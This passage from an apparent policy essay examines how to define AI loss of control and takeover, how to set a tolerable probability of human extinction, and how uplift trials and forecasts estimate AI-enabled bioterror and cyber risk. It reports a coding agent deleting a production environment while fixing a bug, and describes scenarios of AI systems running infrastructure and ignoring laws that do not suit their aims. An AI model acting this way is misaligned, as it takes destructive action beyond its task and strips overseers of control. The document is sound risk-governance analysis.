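The Tencent definition depends entirely on the list of authorized actions. In a simulation the researchers write that list, but real operators seldom write a complete one. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. If the agent's permissions allowed the deletion and no instruction prohibited it, it is unclear whether the agent did anything unauthorized. A company could also improve its score simply by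 authorizing more actions.

### Takeover without deaths

Suppose AI systems run a country's power grid, banks and military logistics. Parliament still meets and passes laws, but the systems carry out only those that suit their own aims, and no one can remove them without causing a blackout. Nobody has died, so no casualty threshold has been crossed.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for outcomes in which humanity survives but is locked indefinitely into a dystopia or a marginal role. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 work by Bales that distinguishes three ways people could lose power. AI systems might actively rule over humans (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or come to play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Someone looking for a coup would notice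 domination but could easily miss the other two.

People could be disenfranchised without any AI system disobeying them. Kulveit and co-authors argued in 2025 that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them in each, without any system seizing power. If officials authorize every step, this would not count as loss of control under the Tencent test. Bengio and colleagues leave such "passive" scenarios out of their section on loss of control and discuss similar ones partly under human autonomy. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when they lost it.

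Chin and colleagues think writers on loss of control rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, citizens who cannot switch off their AI administrators remain in control if they still decide what they want and get it. The EU code's wording would count them as having lost control, because they can no longer shut the model down. People can also lose control in Chin and colleagues' sense without any AI gaining it, for instance if a malfunction wrecks the food supply. But the definition is far too wide to serve as a trigger for regulation, since Chin and colleagues themselves say that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time.

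A legal definition of takeover would have to address the word "permanently", because nobody can observe permanence, and an official who waits for proof of it will be unable to act. A drafter could instead set a fixed period, for example by saying that a takeover has occurred when a government has tried for a year to remove AI systems from its power grid or armed forces and failed. An inspector could check whether this had happened, but the definition would also cover a crisis that people resolve in the fourteenth month, and it would miss a takeover in which no government dares to try.

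## Setting a tolerable probability of human extinction

A drafter setting a risk tolerance for extinction has to choose only a probability, because the harm is already fixed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI governance has largely skipped this choice, which lets developers call their systems safe without an agreed level of risk to compare them with. Several methods exist for choosing the probability, but the limits they produce range from almost any risk short of certainty to less than one in a quintillion per year.

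### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

The simplest method is to take the probability regulators allow for a smaller disaster and lower it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said that if a one in ten million chance per year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the figure for extinction "has got to be one in 100 million [to] one in a billion" (Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*).

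Russell therefore makes the reactor limit 10 to 100 times stricter. That seems too small a change if the limit should depend on the number of deaths. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many, and a proportional limit would be one in ten trillion.

The starting figure can also be disputed. American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024). That limit is a thousand times looser than Russell's figure for a meltdown. Making it 10 to 100 times stricter for extinction, as before, would give a limit of one in 100,000 to one in a million per year.

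British nuclear regulators use another kind of limit, on the risk to each individual. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. If an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be at the edge of the "broadly acceptable" range, but the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year. A limit on individual risk suits a reactor, because few people live close to it, but such a limit does not account for how many people would die together.

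The aviation limit of one in a billion is per flight-hour, whereas Russell's is per year. For an AI system that runs all year, or 8,760 hours, the same hourly limit would allow a yearly risk of about one in 114,000, nearly 9,000 times what Russell's limit allows.

The main objection to all these analogies is that regulators chose the limits for accidents that humanity would survive. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault and engineers fix it on other planes. Russell makes a similar point by comparing advanced AI to a plane that the whole world boards and that never lands. The analogies therefore give drafters a reason to be stricter than aviation regulators, but they don't show how much stricter.

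### Extending a frequency–fatality curve

A frequency–fatality curve links the permitted probability of an accident to the number of people it would kill. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, proposed one point on such a curve in its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE regards the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year.

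One can extend HSE's limit to extinction by holding frequency times deaths constant. Fifty deaths at a frequency of one in 5,000 per year is 0.01 expected deaths per year. Dividing that by 8 billion people gives an extinction limit of 1.25 × 10⁻¹² per year, or about one in 800 billion.

This calculation treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as exactly as bad as 1,000 accidents with one death each. Many regulators are more averse to large accidents than that. The general formula is

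maximum frequency for *N* deaths = (1/5,000) × (50/*N*)ᵃ

where *a* is the steepness of the curve. The calculation above uses *a* = 1. With *a* = 2, the steepness of the Dutch nuclear curve, the limit for extinction falls to about one in 130 quintillion per year (a quintillion is 10¹⁸). The Dutch curve itself is stricter still, at about one in 64 sextillion (6.4 × 10²²).

There are two good reasons to prefer a steep curve. A large disaster can overwhelm the hospitals and rescue services that would limit a small one, and extinction also prevents everyone who would have lived later from existing. But a drafter can't use either reason to decide whether *a* should be 1.2 or 2. The choice matters because even an increase from 1 to 1.2 makes the limit about 44 times stricter.

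The larger problem is the range the curve has to cover. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as HSE's 50-death accident, and nobody has experience of how society should trade off risks across that range. HSE warned that its criterion applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam, and a misaligned AI system differs from a chemical plant much more than a dam does.

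The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, started from a different policy and reached a figure between the results for *a* = 1 and *a* = 2. He was responding to concern that a particle collider at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists calculated that the probability of this happening over the collider's ten-year life was below two in 100 million, a bound they called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and pointed out that it still allowed 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious bound, one in 100,000, allowed 60,000 expected deaths.

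Kent then compared these figures with British policy on radiation hazards. He concluded that consistency with this policy required a risk of global catastrophe no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even if future generations were given no value. That is over a thousand times stricter than the limit obtained by extending HSE's directly. He also thought there was a respectable case for a limit many orders of magnitude lower, to allow for risk aversion and future lives.

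Kent did not think the collider was dangerous. The physicists also had theoretical arguments that killer strangelets could not exist or form, which experts generally found convincing. A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ may be usable when physicists can almost rule out a disaster. AI developers have no comparable arguments or evidence, so the same limit would in practice ban any system that might plausibly take over.

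### The natural extinction rate

A drafter could require that AI add no more extinction risk than natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes already pose. Citing the philosopher Toby Ord, Growiec and Prettner (2026) write in *The Economics of p(doom)* that humanity would probably last at least a few hundred thousand years, perhaps millions, if it faced only natural risks. If the yearly risk is constant, the expected lifespan in years is one divided by that risk, so a lifespan of a million years corresponds to a yearly risk of one in a million.

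The length of human history is some evidence that the natural risk of extinction is low. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk were as high as one in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about *e*^(−14.3), or less than one in a million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and co-authors used this reasoning in 2019 to argue that the true rate is almost certainly lower.

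If AI were allowed to pose an extinction risk equal to the natural rate, it would double the risk humanity faces from nature alone, and it isn't obvious why that should be acceptable. American nuclear policy also sets its limit relative to existing risks, but more cautiously. *Affirmative safety* explains that the risk of death from reactor accidents must stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. If the natural extinction rate is one in a million per year, 0.1% of it is one in a billion per year, which is also Russell's stricter figure.

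The comparison also depends on which existing dangers the drafter includes. Growiec and Prettner suggest that nuclear and biological weapons may shorten humanity's expected lifespan by a factor of ten or a hundred. If the drafter adds these to the baseline, the permitted risk from AI rises by the same factor. Governments could then loosen the limit on AI by building more nuclear weapons, which is absurd. A baseline of only natural risks avoids this, but it measures what people have had to live with, such as the risk from asteroids, which nobody ever decided was worth taking.

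### Weighing extinction against economic growth

All the limits so far leave out what people might gain from AI. Economists include it by asking what chance of extinction would be worth accepting in return for much faster growth.

Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner choosing whether to build transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, AI systems take over the important decisions. Either they share human goals and consumption grows by 30% a year, or they don't and everyone dies at once. Call the total wellbeing of all future years *W*₀ without the AI and *W*₁ with a benevolent one, and count extinction as zero. The planner is indifferent when (1 − *p*) × *W*₁ = *W*₀, so the highest acceptable probability of extinction is

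*p* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁

In the baseline case, this comes to 0.28%, or about one in 360. (One passage of the paper prints 0.0028%, but the table of results and the formula both give 0.28%.)

Two assumptions do most of the work. The planner discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year, so a year of good life two centuries from now counts for about a 400th of one today. The planner is also risk-averse, meaning that extra consumption adds less and less to wellbeing. A parameter θ sets how quickly the value falls. At the baseline θ of 1.5, wellbeing from consumption *C* is

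*u* = 2 × (1 − 1/√*C*)

which can never exceed 2. *C* is a multiple of the minimum that a person needs to survive.

The published results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times this minimum. At that level, wellbeing is already at 99.5% of its maximum, so the planner has almost nothing to gain from further growth and should accept almost no risk of extinction. Even infinitely fast growth would raise the acceptable risk only to about 0.36%.

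A 47,000-to-1 ratio of today's consumption to the survival minimum is hard to believe. It seems to come from measuring consumption in dollars per person per year and setting the minimum at one dollar. If the minimum were a hundredth of today's consumption, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6.2%, roughly 22 times the 0.28% figure. That figure therefore depends on the choice of minimum as well as on the better-known assumptions.

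Growiec and Prettner's own results vary far more when they change θ. The figures below are for 30% growth.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

A rich enough future can outweigh a large chance of death only when θ is 1 or lower, because wellbeing then has no ceiling. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which they say most estimates of individual risk aversion support, but raising θ from just 1 to 1.5 cuts the acceptable risk from 45% to 0.28% at a 3% discount rate.

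At θ = 1, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts a higher risk of extinction, because survivors would enjoy the extra growth for many years and the planner gives the later ones more weight. But if extinction would come only after a delay, caring more about the future makes the planner more cautious. In the baseline case, the planner would build an AI that was *certain* to kill everyone, provided extinction came at least 196 years later. I doubt many voters would accept this implication of a 3% discount rate.

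Growiec and Prettner build on a 2024 model by the Stanford economist Chad Jones, in which society can switch the AI off. In his simplest version, AI raises growth to 10% a year and adds a 1% chance of extinction each year. Using it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because 10% more consumption then outweighs a 1% chance of death. Jones starts with a year of life worth six years' consumption, and this value rises as people get richer and have more to lose. At θ = 1, the value reaches ten years' consumption after 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer, and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. At θ = 2, society stops using the AI after four and a half years, with an accumulated chance of extinction of about 4%.

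AI might also cure diseases. Growiec and Prettner accept that this would favour the gamble whatever the other assumptions, because the planner would then weigh the lives at risk against lives saved as well as against consumption.

The strongest reason to doubt these models is that they take θ from individual behavior. Someone who accepts a risky job knows their family and country will continue if they die. Growiec and Prettner cite work suggesting that evolution should make people more averse to a risk that everyone shares than to an equal risk that each person faces separately, and they ask readers to treat their results with caution.

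The planner also has to choose between building the AI now and never building it, but waiting is often better. On the baseline figures, a ten-year delay would reduce total wellbeing by only about 0.09%, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. A planner who could wait should therefore reject many gambles below the 0.28% limit.

Finally, the model can't be used to set a tolerable probability of takeover. Growiec and Prettner assume that 30% growth requires AI systems to irreversibly take over decision-making, so even their best outcome would violate a goal that rules out takeover as well as extinction.

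### Compton's three in a million

At least one official seems to have set a limit of this kind in practice. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so that limit allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

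Compton's figure has little support. Kent found no probability in the Los Alamos analysis, only physical arguments that a runaway reaction could not happen. In 2000, through an intermediary, he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, about the figure. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large as an estimate. Kent still infers that Compton considered a real risk of about that size borderline acceptable. But Compton was weighing a wartime project against the possibility of a German bomb, a justification that a company releasing a commercial product does not have.

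In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students defined a "Compton constant" for AI, the probability that a race to build advanced AI ends in loss of control. Tegmark urged companies to calculate it. The constant is an estimate of the actual risk, whereas Compton's three in a million was a limit on it, so calculating the constant would not tell a company whether the risk was acceptable.

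### Zero tolerance

Some people would reject every number above and accept only zero. Russell told Whitworth that we can't board the plane "unless we are absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". A limit of zero has moral appeal because officials wouldn't have to decide what chance of killing everyone is small enough. They also wouldn't have to make arbitrary choices of θ and steepness.

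No developer could meet a limit of zero taken literally, because nobody can show that a new AI system has no chance of causing human extinction. The same is true of a new vaccine factory or virology laboratory. A limit of zero therefore bans every system it covers, and the drafter has to decide which systems those are. A ban on anything with a conceivable path to extinction would include harmless software. A ban on systems above some level of ability is workable, but the operative limit is then the level of ability rather than the probability of extinction.

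Zero tolerance can also increase the total risk. Suppose an AI system would add a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year but cut the chance from engineered pandemics by three in a million. A zero-tolerance rule limited to AI risk would forbid the system, leaving humanity in more danger. Growiec and Prettner note that AI could just as well raise these other risks, for example by designing pathogens, so a developer who claimed such a benefit would need good evidence for it.

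### Per year, per model or per company

The proposed limits use different units, so they are easy to misread. The last column below applies each limit to a population of 8 billion.

| Source of the limit | Highest probability | Period | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, baseline | 0.28% | once | 22 million |
| Compton | 3 in a million | once | 24,000 |
| Natural extinction rate | about 1 in a million | per year | 8,000 a year |
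| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | per year | 80 to 8 a year |
| HSE's limit, *a* = 1 | 1 in 800 billion | per year | 1 a century |
| Kent | 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) | per year | 8 in a million years |
| HSE's limit, *a* = 2 | 1 in 130 quintillion | per year | 6 in 100 billion years |

Russell's own comparisons show how the time period a risk covers can be overlooked. He told Whitworth that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Given his limits, this implies a risk of 0.1% per year, which would fit a 10% chance of extinction over a century. In New Delhi a few months later, he said that engineers at AI companies now put the risk at 60 or 70% and that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). That factor matches a risk of 10 to 50% measured against a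 limit of one in 100 million, but only if the whole risk falls within a single year.

One group of collider physicists made a similar mistake. They calculated that the probability of the machine destroying the Earth over ten years was at most two in 100 million, and concluded that it would be safe to run it for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their bound was consistent with a high probability of destruction over that period.

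A yearly limit suits a recurring danger, such as the risk that a plant explodes. But much of the risk from a misaligned system may come at one moment, when a developer first gives it enough access to escape. A one-off risk of 0.28% equals 280,000 years of risk at Russell's looser limit. A drafter who prefers a yearly limit could require developers to count all the future risk from an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, in the year they take it.

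A limit on each model's risk of causing human extinction does not cap the total risk, which can grow as companies release more models. Suppose the limit is one in 100 million per year, and companies release 50 models a year that all stay in use. After ten years there are 500 models, and if each is at the limit and their risks are independent, the total is one in 200,000 per year. The risks may not be independent, however. If the danger comes from a flaw in a training method that every company uses, 500 models could be hardly more dangerous than one. Regulators would have to know how far the models share faults before they could divide a total limit among them.

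If each company had its own limit, a developer could increase its allowance by splitting in two, and every new company would add to the total risk allowed. The most defensible choice is a single limit for the whole world, divided into shares for companies and models, because all developers put the same population at risk. Someone would then have to allocate the shares, including between countries that don't trust each other.

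### Who can consent for everyone

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* revisits the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who estimated in 1969 that the public accepted voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. Extinction risk from AI is involuntary for nearly everyone, because people can't opt out of the risk that someone else's AI system kills them.

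The people who run AI companies now largely decide how much extinction risk is tolerable. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few company heads and political leaders, with unusually little aversion to such risks, will decide for everyone else. In their model, this would lower θ from 1.5 to below 1 and raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to almost any level. Russell told reporters that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*).

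Brookhaven's safety case for its collider relied on physicists the laboratory had chosen to consult, and one group withdrew its claim that its bounds were reassuring only after Kent criticised it. Kent therefore wanted the limit on extinction risk agreed before anyone proposed a risky experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in it. The same procedure would suit AI, although companies are already building the systems that the limit would cover.

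Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set a limit, and note that American nuclear regulators consulted the public on theirs. A national regulator answers to a government that voters can remove. But Americans are only about 4% of the people who would die, so an American agency's approval can't stand for the consent of the rest. A treaty would cover more of them, though many governments that signed it would not have asked their citizens.

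Requiring unanimous consent to a risk of extinction would amount to zero tolerance, because at least one person in 8 billion would refuse any risk. Children and future generations can't consent at all. Refusing the risk also affects people who had no say, including patients who might have lived if AI had found a cure, so requiring consent doesn't automatically favour caution.

Public reactions are also a poor guide to what probability people would accept. Kent notes that Compton's figure of three in a million caused no controversy when an American magazine printed it in 1959. In September 2026, a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A senior colleague backed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, which added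 to the alarm. These episodes suggest that people object to a risk of one in ten, and perhaps that they can overlook three in a million when it concerns a test that is already over. They are little evidence of how people would react to one in a thousand or one in a billion. A survey could ask about those figures directly, but it would also have to state the benefits and the period, since a person who accepts a one-in-a-million risk once may not accept it every year.

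## Estimating the probability of a mass-casualty misuse event

A limit on the probability of a catastrophe is useful only if someone can estimate the actual probability. For misuse, analysts can run an experiment to measure a model's uplift over other tools, then use a risk model to estimate the resulting attacks and deaths.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups that attempt the same task. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. The researchers decide beforehand which result, called the endpoint, will count as success. Because the assignment was random, a difference in success rates too large to be luck should come from the AI.

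Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use a safe substitute task. They also have to choose a baseline to compare the AI with. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an association of AI companies, in May 2025 OpenAI's framework compared its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic's with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever else was available at the time. A new model might help much more than a 2021 search engine but no more than last year's chatbots. If the baseline keeps moving, many small improvements could add up to a large danger without any single model showing much uplift. A baseline fixed to one year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic over time.

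### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial run in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked through 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked.

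Five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them. The endpoint, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

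| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

On the main endpoint, the AI group did slightly worse, but with nine successes in total the difference means very little. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

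They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave the estimate of 1.42 for a typical task. Under the model, the probability that AI helped at all is about 85%. The researchers had not planned this analysis beforehand, so it deserves less trust than the registered endpoint. But other results also suggest that AI helped. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group for 21 of them.

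The AI models were little help, even though they beat experts on written tests, partly because they often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents and novices could not easily spot the errors. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

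The trial could understate the danger, since later models are more capable and a determined attacker might use them better than the participants used theirs. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial could also overstate the danger, because participants were given a working laboratory and all their materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants also did the steps separately, and some steps were simpler than those an attacker would face.

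### Problems on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63–6.87). Experts had also tried four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

Both studies used AI models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The screen study's result would trigger a rule that required stronger safeguards once a model doubled a novice's success, but the laboratory trial's result would not. The screen study is a poorer guide to harm. Its AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the fourfold figure largely reflects how much the models know and how readily people accept their answers. Still,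 a trained technician, or a novice with better manual skills, could use that knowledge.

AI companies have made decisions on less evidence than either study offers. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's internal trials with novices found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also report that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. In a trial that small, one unusually able participant can change the result.

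Earlier public studies, including Mouton et al. (2024) and Patwardhan et al. (2024), mostly had people look up information or write plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., December 2024) reviewed the field and judged the studies nascent, often speculative, or limited in method and transparency. The laboratory trial addresses much of the criticism about method, but only for one step toward an attack.

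### From uplift to deaths

Engineers have long estimated the chance of accidents that have never happened by breaking them into parts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the practice to a 1975 American reactor study that assigned a probability to each component failure and combined the probabilities. They held a workshop of 22 experts on doing the same for AI and concluded that there is no agreed method, even though developers are supposed to use "state of the art" risk modelling under the EU's code of practice.

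For misuse, the simplest version is

expected deaths per year = people who would try × attempts per person per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per successful attack

Uplift changes the third factor directly. It may also change the first, if people who would have thought an attack hopeless now decide to try.

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the risk from attacks that kill more than 50 people. Every number in this table is invented except the uplift ratio, which is the laboratory trial's estimate.

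| Factor | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try | 20 | 5–80 |
| Attempts per person per year | 0.5 | 0.25–1 |
| Chance of success without AI | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Ratio by which AI raises that chance | 1.4 | 0.74–2.62 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 250 | 60–1,000 |

Without AI, the central estimates give 20 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century, and 2.5 expected deaths a year. With AI, they give 1.4 attacks a century and 3.5 expected deaths a year.

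The uncertainty is far larger than that difference. Write *k* for how many times too high or too low a central estimate might be, which is about 4 for the number of people, 2 for attempts, 10 for success, 1.9 for uplift and 4 for deaths. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical in this multiplying sense, the combined uncertainty is

*k* = exp √((ln 4)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 1.9)² + (ln 4)²) ≈ 24

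The expected deaths could therefore be anywhere from about 0.15 to 83 a year. Multiplying all the worst cases together would give a factor of about 600 instead of 24, but every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction.

Even if a perfect uplift trial showed that the ratio was exactly 1.4, this range would narrow only from a factor of 24 to a factor of 22. The trial would help much more in estimating how many deaths AI adds. At a ratio of 0.74, AI prevents 0.65 deaths a year, perhaps by misleading attackers, and at 2.62 it adds about four. Better trials could settle whether AI increases deaths, which is the first thing a regulator needs to know under a law based on marginal risk.

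The example also assumes that the ratio of 1.4 for a single laboratory task holds for a whole attack, which involves many tasks. If three stages each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would be 2.7 times as high.

### An epidemic started by one person

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), at the research organisation GovAI, built a full model of this kind for individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti asked what would follow if a trial found that AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and AI could also help plan the attack.

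He estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody added safeguards. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, although in about 99 years out of 100 the actual number would be zero. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave a median estimate of 8,000, with a similarly wide range.

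Most of the increase comes from science graduates, because they far outnumber people with doctorates. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and the money for the equipment, and that 20 million science graduates have the money. Raising the graduates' success rate from 1% to 11% therefore adds far more potential attackers than doubling the rate among people with doctorates.

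The Hong trial allows a rough check on whether mid-2025 AI models met Righetti's ten-point condition. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's, and the published counts imply a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 points for the difference. Those models therefore probably fell short, especially since his condition requires a complete procedure rather than separate steps.

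Righetti grades the evidence behind each factor:

| Factor | Evidence | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | High | Degree and wealth statistics |
| Share who could make the virus | Low | Divided experts; trials may help |
| Share who could carry out the rest of the plan | Medium | No direct data; trials may help |
| Share who would try | Low | Comparisons with other violence; surveys |
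| Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 | Low | No public estimate |
| Deaths if it does | High | Natural pandemics |

Righetti used several kinds of evidence to estimate how many people would try, which no laboratory trial can measure. Past cases of people pursuing unconventional weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per year for every million science graduates. Publicly known attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest 0.1 per million people. Counting people with extreme beliefs, and the share who act on them, gives a lower bound that could be as small as 0.00002, while some forecasters' survey answers implied 100, a difference of a factor of five million. Righetti settled on 0.03 for science graduates, with a range from ten times lower to ten times higher, which is narrower than the spread among his sources.

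### Cyberattacks, measured in dollars

Cybercrime happens every day, so its baseline is easier to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by SaferAI, describes nine risk models for attackers ranging from amateur phishers to state spies. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The starting values come from threat intelligence and past cases.

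The AI part rests on judgement, not on a trial with novice hackers. Murray and colleagues took two public tests of AI hacking skill and asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve a given task from those tests. The experts answered, discussed their answers and then answered again. Each scenario required about 50 estimates per expert, so they covered only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had an AI model play five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible ones.

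The results suggest that the AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues think the risk fell in those two partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which excluded the rare, very costly attacks that raise an average. On the one scenario that both humans and simulated experts estimated, the humans predicted a much larger rise in risk, by more than a factor of ten in places. The researchers published the exact numbers so that experts can see precisely where they disagree. They advise against using them for decisions at this stage, so the numbers aren't fit for a statute.

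The output also can't be compared with a casualty threshold, because each model gives the expected financial loss per year rather than deaths, even for the two scenarios about disrupting infrastructure. A regulator can't compare that loss with California's figure of a billion dollars from a single incident either, because an annual loss may come from many small thefts.

### Asking forecasters

Another approach is to ask people how likely a disaster is. The largest survey of experts on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). They asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

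The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get round their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

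Taken literally, the experts' forecast implied a probability of 1.5% once o3 passed the test. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question some months later, the median was again 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The two panels were different, so each forecaster may have been consistent. Still, a regulator who had planned to tighten the rules at 1% would have done so based on the first survey but not the second.

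Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to predict the results of the Hong trial before they were published. This is a rare chance to check such forecasters against an outcome in their own field.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

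The virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the ranking could be partly luck. Nearly everyone expected AI to help more than it did. This is a reason not to take experts' estimates of uplift at face value, but forecasters who overestimated AI's help in a laboratory trial could still underestimate its help to terrorists.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of a large outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1% before the results, a 200-fold range, and was much narrower afterwards. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so conformity may explain some of the narrowing.

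Disagreement also seems to grow with the number of deaths. In a 2022 tournament summarised in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, specialists in biological risk put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen about four times as high as superforecasters did. Their median estimate for extinction from the same cause was a hundred times as high.

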